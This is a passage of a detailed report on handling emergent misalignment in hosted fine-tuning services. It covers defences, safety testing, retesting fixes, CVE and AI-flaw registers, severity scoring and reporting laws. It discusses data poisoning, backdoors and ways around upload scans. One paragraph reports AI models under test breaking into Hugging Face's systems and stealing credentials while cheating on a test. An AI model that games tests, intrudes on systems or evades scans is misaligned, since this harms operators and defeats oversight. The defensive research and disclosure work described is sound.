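In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) describe a more precise defence that restricts only the parts of the model's internal activity linked to misalignment. They compared an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B with a copy misaligned by training on bad financial advice, and selected 20 internal features that could both cause and reduce the bad behaviour. During later training, they penalised changes to those features, but only in the harmful direction.

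Features found with financial data also protected models trained on six other subjects. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. The defence did better than preventive steering, inoculation prompting or a penalty on changed predictions in the same experiments. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare it with selected safe examples, so it is unclear which of these two leading defences is better.

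The misalignment gradually returned with more passes through the training data. The evidence suggests that the model learned to produce the same behaviour through other internal features. Blocking some of these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower. A provider using this method should therefore test the longest training run customers can request, as well as the default.

Stopping training early is another option. Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at frequent intervals during training on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task (range 75% to 100%) before misalignment appeared.

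The right time to stop training varied even for the same model. Qwen3-235B was still aligned at step 24 in one run, but stayed aligned only until step 12 in another. The provider would therefore have to test several checkpoints in every job. OpenAI saves one after each full pass through the data, which would have been too late in these experiments because misalignment appeared during the first pass.

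Most of these changes need little extra computing. Kaczér and colleagues prepared preventive steering for their models in less than an hour on one GPU. It takes longer to choose settings for each hosted model and check that ordinary customers can still train it. None of the changes repairs models that customers have already tuned, so the provider must retrain those or ask the customers to do it.

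### Testing the tuned model before release

Providers describe fairly limited safety tests. OpenAI's thirteen test categories do not include deception or general hostility, and OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes simulated conversations that test for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and Microsoft keeps only the final verdict of deployable or not deployable. A pass therefore gives a finder no measurement to compare with a later result.

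Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini describes training metrics and an optional evaluation that the customer sets up and pays for. It mentions no required safety test before release. Google may run tests that the guide does not describe, so a finder should ask Google before reporting that it runs none.

The quickest improvement would be to add the usual misalignment questions. A better test would also include them in the format of the customer's training data, which the provider already has. This could reveal misalignment that appears only in a coding product or a fishing application.

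Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training file, questions the original and tuned models, and gives the job a risk score. They tested it on eight harmful tuned models and five benign ones, auditing each 20 times. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the benign audits, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful audits. Testing with only a standard set of harmful requests detected 19.4%.

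Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a burden. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful. The agent would catch about six of those and flag about 100 honest jobs, so people would have to review warnings that were mostly false alarms. The 1% figure is also rough, because it comes from only five benign models. One was trained on insecure code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues later found that this dataset could misalign GPT-4.1 in some contexts, so flagging such a model may not always be a mistake.

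The provider can also look inside the model. Wang and colleagues found a feature they called a "toxic persona" that distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main experiments. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers to their test prompts. Measuring it could give the provider an early warning that outsiders cannot get from the model's answers. OpenAI's description of its tests for customers does not mention this measurement.

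Errors in tests can block honest customers. In another OpenAI forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and that the customer might need to wait a day or two. A provider should record the version and date of each test to help determine whether a different result comes from a change in the test or in the model.

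### Monitoring use and withdrawing the service

Once a model is in use, the provider can filter prompts and replies. Microsoft's default filters, which customers can configure, cover hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to hijack the model through prompts. Such filters may block a reply that recommends a hitman, but they are less likely to block ruinous financial advice that sounds calm and plausible.

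The provider could instead steer the model's activations while it answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Two methods of steering towards honesty reduced the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. On a separate honesty test, both steered models scored higher than the original aligned model, so a provider that measured only honesty would have missed the remaining misalignment.

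Steering is useful as a temporary measure because it can protect models that customers have already tuned. Filtering and closer monitoring can do the same, but they may expose more of a business's conversations to the provider. None of these measures works on weights that a customer has exported.

Withdrawing the service is the most complete measure available to a single provider, and the most disruptive for customers. The provider can limit the disruption by withdrawing only one base model, or by stopping new training while existing models keep running. If the existing models are dangerous, it must switch them off too, including any copies. Microsoft lets customers copy fine-tuned models between regions and subscriptions within their organisation, so disabling the original may not be enough.

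When one company withdraws its service, the flaw also remains in services elsewhere. OpenAI is winding down its service, but Microsoft has scheduled tuned GPT-4o models to remain available until 31 March 2027. A customer that loses access to one service may take the same training file to another. A provider that withdraws a service for safety reasons should therefore explain the flaw so that customers do not recreate it.

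### Repeating the experiment after a fix

The finder should ask which measure the provider has applied, because the most useful tests depend on it. If the provider has blocked the original file, uploading it again will only confirm the block. The provider could lift the block for the finder's test account, or run the original training itself and let the finder question the resulting models.

| Training data | Purpose |
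|---|---|
| The original file | Check whether the reported result still occurs |
| New examples of the same mistake | Check whether the fix depends on that file |
| Bad examples mixed with ordinary ones | Look for misalignment that appears only in some contexts |
| Bad advice on another subject | Check whether the protection is more general |
| A corrected version of the original file | Check that harmless data still works |
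| An unfamiliar but harmless task | Check whether customers can still teach new skills |

The finder should again train at least three new models on the original file, with the same settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of 150 tuned checkpoints, argues that researchers must understand how the random seed and training length affect safety scores before they can judge any remedy.

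Next, the finder should change the examples but keep the same subject. For insecure code, the finder could start with new programming tasks that have the same kinds of security hole, then try different holes or another programming language. If the original file no longer causes misalignment but the new examples do, the provider has probably fixed only the reported case. The finder should send these files privately and should not keep adjusting them to get past the scan, because that would be developing an attack.

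The finder should repeat the original test questions for comparison and add new ones, including some in the format of the training data. If the provider used inoculation prompting, the test should include instructions with similar or opposite wording. If it blocked internal features, at least one training run should use more passes through the data.

To test whthe fix makes the service less useful, the finder should train models on harmless tasks with and without it. One task should resemble normal customer work, such as sorting support requests, and another should require behaviour quite unlike the original model's. The finder should measure accuracy, coherence, and how often the provider rejects harmless files or models. Rejections matter because a service that refused every job would produce no misaligned models but would be useless to customers.

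In the example timetable, the finder has one week to retest the fix before deciding on an extension. That may not be enough time to finish every run, particularly on Google's service, where the default quota may allow only one tuning job at a time. The provider can raise the quota or share the retesting. If time is short, the finder will learn more from new examples on the same subject than from a fourth run on the original file.

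### What a clean result proves

Suppose the finder collects 800 answers after the fix and none is misaligned. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^800. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.0037

The rate is therefore below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of answers, which here gives 3/800, also about 0.4%. This limit applies only to the dataset and questions tested.

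If the 800 answers come from only eight questions, they may provide about as much information as 73 independent answers, as in the earlier example. The upper limit would then be about 4%.

If the judge recognises only 85% of misaligned answers, the limit for 800 independent answers rises from 0.37% to 0.44%. Even an accurate judge flags some good answers, so the finder should have people check every flagged answer instead of requiring zero flags.

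The 0.4% limit also applies only to the model that gave the answers. If three new training runs all produce clean models, the true share of runs that produce a misaligned model could still be as high as 63%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/3) is about 0.63. Ten clean runs reduce that limit to 26%. If almost every run failed before the fix, three clean runs are good evidence of improvement, but they cannot show that failures have become rare.

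### Why one fixed dataset may not be enough

Many different datasets can cause the same misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced it with bad advice about health, law, education, careers, money and car maintenance, and with incorrect mathematics and science. The same toxic persona feature was active in all the misaligned models they examined. They suggest that the original model has already learned about bad characters, and that wrong answers in any of these subjects can strengthen that knowledge.

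Blocking one file does not change this general tendency. Changing the training may help with many files, but a new subject, a longer run or an unusual prompt can still expose a weakness. The provider should therefore describe the result as a fix only for the tested data and settings, unless it has much broader evidence.

Customers need to know which models and dates are affected, what the provider changed, what it tested and what it did not test. They also need instructions for models they tuned before the fix. Example Cloud, the fictional provider in the sample notice, might write:

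> Tuning Example-1 on insecure code could make it give harmful answers about other subjects. Since 15 February 2027 we have added selected safe examples to every supervised tuning job. We repeated the reported training three times. None of the 2,400 answers to our general questions was misaligned, but 2% were when we asked for answers in a code format. The models still wrote insecure code. We have not tested bad advice about medicine, law or money. The added examples do not repair models tuned before 15 February. If you trained one of those models on code, we ask you to check the code for security holes and test the model with the attached questions, in the format your product uses. If it gives harmful answers, we ask you to stop using it and contact us. We will retrain it without charge once you have corrected the data.

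The 2% result may embarrass the provider, but customers with coding products need it more than the perfect score. If the provider leaves it out, the finder should include it in the February publication.

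## Recording the flaw in public registers and legally required reports

A business that fine-tunes a model in June may never see a warning its provider published in February. An entry in a public register gives the flaw a permanent name that people can search for later. Under the current CVE rules, poisoned training data has a fair chance of getting a CVE number, but accidental misalignment has very little, so most findings of broad misalignment belong in a register for AI flaws. Reporting laws place duties on companies, not on the people who find flaws, and usually apply only after serious harm.

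### How a flaw gets a CVE number

Hundreds of organisations, called numbering authorities, can assign CVE numbers. They include software companies, research groups and national response teams, and each covers a stated set of products or discoveries. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first decision to the authority with the most suitable scope, usually the company that makes the product.

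If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses to assign a number or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, another authority must assign the number. If the flaw is still secret and the authority denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder must use a dispute process. A finder who expects a refusal may therefore do better to ask again after publication.

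A record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw, state its type or cause, and link to a public page about the flaw. The type normally comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The record cannot be the first public account of the flaw, so someone has to publish an advisory before it or at the same time.

This format works well for a conventional flaw in an AI product. For example, a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, let attackers read private discussions through prompt injection (hidden instructions to a language model). CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of the record that lists the affected versions, such as those from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5. An administrator can check the installed version against this list to see whether to update.

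Keller points out in *No CVE, no problem?* that a CVE number lets defenders connect advisories, scanners and patches from different suppliers. The number can also have legal consequences. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists numbered vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and federal agencies must fix those within a set time, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io.

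Customers of a hosted service have no patch to install, but a CVE number for the flaw could still alert them to check models they tuned earlier. Companies disagree about whether hosted flaws need these numbers. Microsoft and Google assign them to some cloud flaws that require no action from customers, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). OpenAI (2025) generally does not reserve them for flaws on its own servers.

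### Whether broad misalignment qualifies

The current CVE definition is wider than the version that Cattell and colleagues quoted, because it also covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to breach a security policy, even an implicit one. However, authorities should not accept a behaviour unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Accidental misalignment will usually fail this test, because it harms people without helping an attacker.

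Two other obstacles make deliberate safeguard removal hard to record. Authorities should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to a product as a flaw, and fine-tuning is such a change. They should also reject most ways of getting past "inherently imperfect" detection. A provider could describe its upload scan this way, and the finder would then need to show that the scan is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault, such as skipping part of every file.

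The same objection about the scan applies to poisoned training data, but the case for counting it as a vulnerability is stronger. Under the rules, an authority may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to be malicious, as with a backdoor. Keller reports that the CVE Program's AI working group reached a similar view on prompt injection. The group's early conclusions were that simple detection bypasses generally did not qualify, but hidden functionality could.

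Several rules help the finder. An authority cannot refuse a number only because the product uses AI, and it should assign one whether or not a fix exists. If it can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign the number so that people can discuss the problem. It must also offer a way to request numbers without accepting terms that restrict publication of the record. A provider that accepts requests only under a non-disclosure agreement loses its right to decide first.

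OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy explicitly excludes model behaviour. Because OpenAI has announced this exclusion in advance, the finder can take a published finding to the supervising organisation, which must make its own decision. The finder should expect delays, since a CISA official described growing queues at the authorities that handle cases nobody else will take, at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July.

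The CVE Program has been slow to issue AI-specific guidance. In December 2024 a board member warned that outside organisations might define the scope of CVE for AI if the programme did not. By October 2025 its working group had drafted a playbook on problems such as prompt injection. The group thought most issues arose in applications rather than in the models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). The August 2026 rules contain no separate test for AI, so a finder has to argue from the general rules.

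A newer pilot programme has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign identification numbers to vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This authority does not cover bad behaviour by the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches a security property, and whether a CVE number would help users fix that particular model. It argues that the answer to both questions is almost always no, because weaknesses such as memorised data affect machine learning in general.

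The second part of this argument is weak for broad misalignment. When Domingues and colleagues tuned eight models on the same harmful datasets, the results ranged from almost no change to severe misalignment. A customer choosing between those models would benefit from knowing which ones the flaw affects. The first part is stronger, since models normally learn from the examples they are trained on, including bad ones.

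NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for poisoned data that plants a backdoor in a particular set of weights. In a hosted service, those weights usually belong to a single customer and nobody else can use them. Giving a register number to the poisoned dataset, or to the gap in the provider's scan, would protect more people than giving one to the weights.

### Product, version and fix

If an authority accepted the finding, it would list the affected product as the fine-tuning service together with a named base model. It could not list the finder's own tuned model, because authorities must not assign ID numbers to vulnerabilities that people create deliberately for research.

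The version is harder to state. Base models often have dated names, but a provider can change its upload scan, training software or safety tests without telling customers. The rules accept dates as well as version numbers, so the record could list training jobs from a certain period. The finder can support those dates with job identifiers.

If the provider's fix reduces the misalignment rate but doesn't eliminate it, the record should give the date of the fix and the remaining rate, and state that the date applies only to new training jobs. The authority may then keep the flaw's existing number or assign a new one. A new number would make sense if the remaining misalignment appeared only in a particular context, such as answers formatted as code, and needed a separate repair.

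### One entry or several

The main test for giving two problems separate numbers is whether a company could fix one without fixing the other. OpenAI and Google can change their services independently, so the same training method would normally get a separate number for each service. Products that share vulnerable code must share a number. Two companies that tune the same open-weight model might fall under that rule, but it is unclear whether weights count as code. When an authority is unsure whether products share code, it should use separate numbers.

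Different datasets on one service raise a similar problem, since insecure code, bad medical advice and sequences of numbers can all cause broad misalignment. There is a case for three entries if the provider has to block each kind of data separately, but there should be only one if a single change to training would stop all three. Wang and colleagues found the same internal feature active in all their misaligned models, which favours a single entry. The rules also favour a single entry when the authority cannot tell whether two problems can be fixed independently.

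One entry per service, listing the affected models and datasets, would therefore be a sensible starting point. The number of entries may soon matter more. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record plans in September to require separate numbers for separate vulnerabilities, which the rules had only recommended.

If Anthropic is a CVE numbering authority for Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon would have to let Anthropic decide first whether to assign a CVE number to any flaw that Amazon traced to the model itself. Amazon would decide first for a flaw in its own upload checks.

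### A sample record

The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues shows how a record might look. The record's number is fictional and uses the prefix CVE-1900, which the rules reserve for examples.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | CVE-1900-0001 |
| Supplier and product | OpenAI, hosted supervised fine-tuning |
| Affected models | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
| Status unknown | Other base models on the service |
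| Dates | From February 2025 or earlier; end date unknown |
| Fixed version | None listed |
| Type or cause | Training on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects; no exact CWE match |
| Tag | exclusively-hosted-service |
| Description | Tuning GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security holes can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. About 20% of its answers to eight test questions were misaligned, compared with none before tuning. Tuning on secure code did not have this effect. GPT-4.1 is also affected. |
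| Public reference | The *Nature* paper by Betley and colleagues |
| Credit (optional) | Betley and colleagues |

A reporter can fill in every required field from the finding. The main difficulty is persuading an authority that the behaviour has a security impact. The record has no field for a misalignment rate or a control model, so these details have to go in the description, which people can read but automatic scanners can make little use of.

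The tag means that the product exists only as a hosted service. The authority would have to remove the tag if the record also listed an open-weight model that customers can run themselves.

### Registers for AI flaws

Other registers accept findings that the CVE Program would reject. Longpre and colleagues compared the reporting forms of the three best-known ones.

| System | Main purpose | Length of form | Best use for a fine-tuning flaw |
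|---|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Catalogues failures of AI systems, including ones without an attacker | 13–19 fields | Accidental misalignment |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogues the methods attackers use against AI systems, with case studies | 53 fields | A demonstrated poisoning attack |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did | 19 fields | A tuned model that has hurt someone |
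| FLARE-AI | Prepares one report for several recipients | 17–30 fields | Any of these, particularly if several companies are involved |

AVID is the closest substitute for a CVE record when misalignment is accidental. It numbers its entries, so papers and advisories can refer to a flaw by the same number. But an AVID number has much less practical effect than a CVE number, because most companies' security tools do not check for AVID numbers.

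MITRE ATLAS is more useful for describing the method of attack than for warning customers of a particular service. Longpre and colleagues found that its reporting form offers no route to public disclosure. AIID publishes reports and accepts anonymous ones, which might help an employee of a business whose chatbot has harmed someone. It also accepts reports of hazards that have not yet caused harm, but readers could find it hard to tell a laboratory result from a real accident unless the entry is very clear.

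Using several registers makes duplicates likely, so the finder should give each entry the same title, a link to the main advisory, and any CVE or AVID number.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI grew out of a comparison of 12 reporting systems. Four belonged to AI companies (one each to Anthropic and Google, and two to OpenAI), and the other eight to coordinators, databases and similar bodies. Only three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, compared with 53 for MITRE ATLAS.

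The forms often failed to collect information a provider would need. Most had a field for the model's name but no standard one for its version or for how the reporter had accessed it. A report about "Claude" could concern Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, which would be important during an embargo.

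Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, six for incident databases and four for coordination bodies. Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by filing reports on real flaws they had found. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. The form therefore has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows only the relevant ones.

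The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material depicting children?

The answers to the first two questions determine which questions follow. If the answer to the third is yes, FLARE-AI directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because possessing the evidence may be illegal.

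A finder who has studied only accidental misalignment can still reasonably answer yes to the second question if an attacker could plant the same data.

FLARE-AI produces the report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of data so that other software can interpret it. If the report names an affected model, the system can select the model's developer and the relevant coordinators and databases as recipients. The finder can also download the report and send it privately, because FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

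When the system launched on 1 July 2026, it could send reports directly to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. A finder should therefore wait for an acknowledgement before assuming that a provider has received notice, especially if the embargo runs from the date of receipt.

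CERT/CC, which receives FLARE-AI reports through its VINCE platform, can assign a CVE number or publish a vulnerability note, according to Carnegie Mellon University. A note may be more realistic for broad misalignment, as it was for the weakness in Cylance's malware detector.

The experts' advice probably made FLARE-AI easier to use, but it is too early to say whether the system gets flaws fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and coordination to future research.

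### Proposals for a coordinating body

FLARE-AI carries out part of an earlier plan. At a 2024 workshop, researchers called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings. The resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), proposed a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company or other group it concerned.

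Gleave and Barton-Cooper want a clearinghouse with more power. It would check who its reporters are, grade each jailbreak against a common standard and notify all affected companies and government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay them a bounty funded by the AI companies. It would also publish figures on how often people found jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes took.

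A common grading system would also help with fine-tuning flaws, because each provider now judges its own. But the proposal is for jailbreaks in leading models, and a body with that remit might neglect smaller companies that tune open-weight models. Identity checks could also exclude independent researchers. The companies would fund the body, so they could threaten to stop paying if they disliked the figures it published. Fixed payments over several years would reduce that risk.

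A central store of unfixed flaws would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and it is one reason FLARE-AI keeps no reports. A clearinghouse would find it harder to avoid, because it would need evidence for grading, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest it might also host shared datasets for building defences. In a fine-tuning case, the evidence could include a poisoned file that still works.

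Even a specialist AI company can fail to keep intruders out. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. *Policy Pulse* reports that Hugging Face could not identify the source for five days. The models were trying to cheat on a test, not looking for flaw reports, but a person who wanted such reports might use similar methods.

A coordinator can limit the damage by storing less. For a hosted service, it could keep the job identifiers and let the provider examine the training file on the provider's own machines. It could hold evidence for different companies separately and delete dangerous files once the relevant providers have confirmed the result. The coordinator would still have to keep some information in one place to notice when two reports describe the same flaw.

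### Severity scores

A CVE record names a vulnerability but does not tell anyone how urgently to fix it. Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the core of the impact score is:

Impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If all three are 0, the overall score is 0, however easily the flaw occurs. None of the three categories covers harmful advice, so a flaw that leads an accidentally misaligned model to recommend hiring a hitman could score 0.

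Poisoned data can get a higher score. Suppose an attacker who needs no special access posts a file online and relies on a customer to train on it. The base score is 4.3 if the scorer rates the change to the model as a low loss of integrity, and 6.5 if the scorer rates it as a high loss. Neither score depends on the misalignment rate.

Evaluators disagree about the severity of flaws even in ordinary software. *Policy Pulse* reports that when the US Commerce Department's inspector general tested severity scores from the National Vulnerability Database, independent evaluators agreed only 12% of the time. A new severity scale for AI should pass a similar test before anyone relies on it.

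Anthropic has already developed a severity scale for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, with its partners in Project Glasswing and with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want other developers to join and to create similar scales for other dangers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks will never be fully solved, so organisations need a common way to decide which ones to deal with first.

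The same argument applies to broad misalignment. However, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework would be a poor measure of it, because the framework grades help with cyberattacks, which a misaligned model may still refuse to give.

A scale for misalignment would need to estimate how much harm the behaviour could do in ordinary use. A simple starting point is:

Harmful answers per day = M × Q × r × h

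M is the number of affected models in use, and Q is the number of questions each receives per day. r is the increase in the share of misaligned answers over a control model, and h is the share of those answers that could hurt someone who followed them. With 20 models, 1,000 questions a day, an increase of 6 percentage points and one misaligned answer in ten dangerous, the result is 20 × 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.1 = 120 extra dangerous answers a day. If a fix lowers r to 0.4 percentage points, the result falls to 8. These figures are illustrative.

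The finder can measure r, and independent people can estimate h by labelling a sample of answers, but only the provider is likely to know M and Q. The finder can therefore rate the behaviour but not its full effect. A provider that disputes the severity should disclose at least a rough figure for how many models are affected.

The scale should record the worst plausible harm separately from this number, because a hundred pieces of poor investment advice are not equivalent to one answer that leads to a death. It should also record whether ordinary customer data can cause the problem, whether the misalignment appears only in certain contexts, and whether the provider's safety tests detect it.

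The GitLab record offers a precedent for keeping such judgements separate. It includes three from CISA: nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw, an attacker could not easily automate attacks, and the technical impact was total. A short list like this gives customers more useful information than an average score.

### When the law requires a report

Most AI reporting laws distinguish a flaw shown in a test from an incident, which is a real event that has caused harm. If a finder trains a misaligned model on their own account and questions it in private, nobody has yet been harmed. These laws also place reporting duties on the companies that develop or supply AI products, not on outside finders.

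| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
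| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days; sooner for deaths and the gravest disruption |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | Warning in 24 hours, assessment in 72 hours, final report in 14 days |

**California's SB 53** covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its four kinds of critical safety incident include death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or otherwise accesses them without authorisation, and death or injury after a loss of control over the model. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, such as expert help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

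The fourth kind of incident is the only one that might apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit. A tuned model that says it wants to rule the world in answer to a test question would not qualify. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they are not required to.

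**New York's RAISE Act** sets a shorter deadline than California's law for the same broad type of event. **Illinois's SB 315**, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is a similar law. A large developer that operates in all three states should check each law's definitions and deadlines.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting than California's law. Its definition of a serious incident includes one that leads, even indirectly, to a person's death or serious harm to their health. Suppose a customer's misaligned chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and a user ends up in hospital. The provider of the underlying model would probably have to report this if the EU classes the model as posing systemic risk. California would probably not require a report unless the event also involved a loss of control or a catastrophic risk.

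The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets more exact deadlines for an initial report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most cases of serious harm to health. The deadline for a death is ten days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code, but Meta declined. Signatories also agree to look for signs of serious incidents in research papers and public databases, so a finder's published evidence of actual harm could prompt a report even if the finder never contacted the provider.

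The customer may have duties too if it uses the tuned model in a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Since late 2025 the EU has been revising the dates on which its high-risk rules start, so the customer needs to check which already apply. Fine-tuning alone will rarely make the customer responsible for the general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

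The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities under the **EU Cyber Resilience Act** applies only when an attacker is involved, so accidental misalignment does not trigger it. Poisoned data could trigger it if criminals were using the data against a product the Act covers. The Act mainly covers software and devices that companies sell, and the remote services those products depend on. It may not cover a fine-tuning service sold on its own, but it would probably cover a home assistant that relies on a tuned model.

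These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. *Policy Pulse* noted in late July that the EU's reporting platform was not yet running, and that a manufacturer must tell government bodies about an attack even if no fix exists. An embargo agreement cannot override that duty, so the finder and provider should allow for confidential reports to regulators when they agree on embargo dates.

A private notice can start a legal deadline if the provider first learns of an incident from it. The finder should therefore state plainly whether anyone has been harmed, when, and what the evidence is. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office, so sending a report through it does not fulfil a company's legal duty to report.
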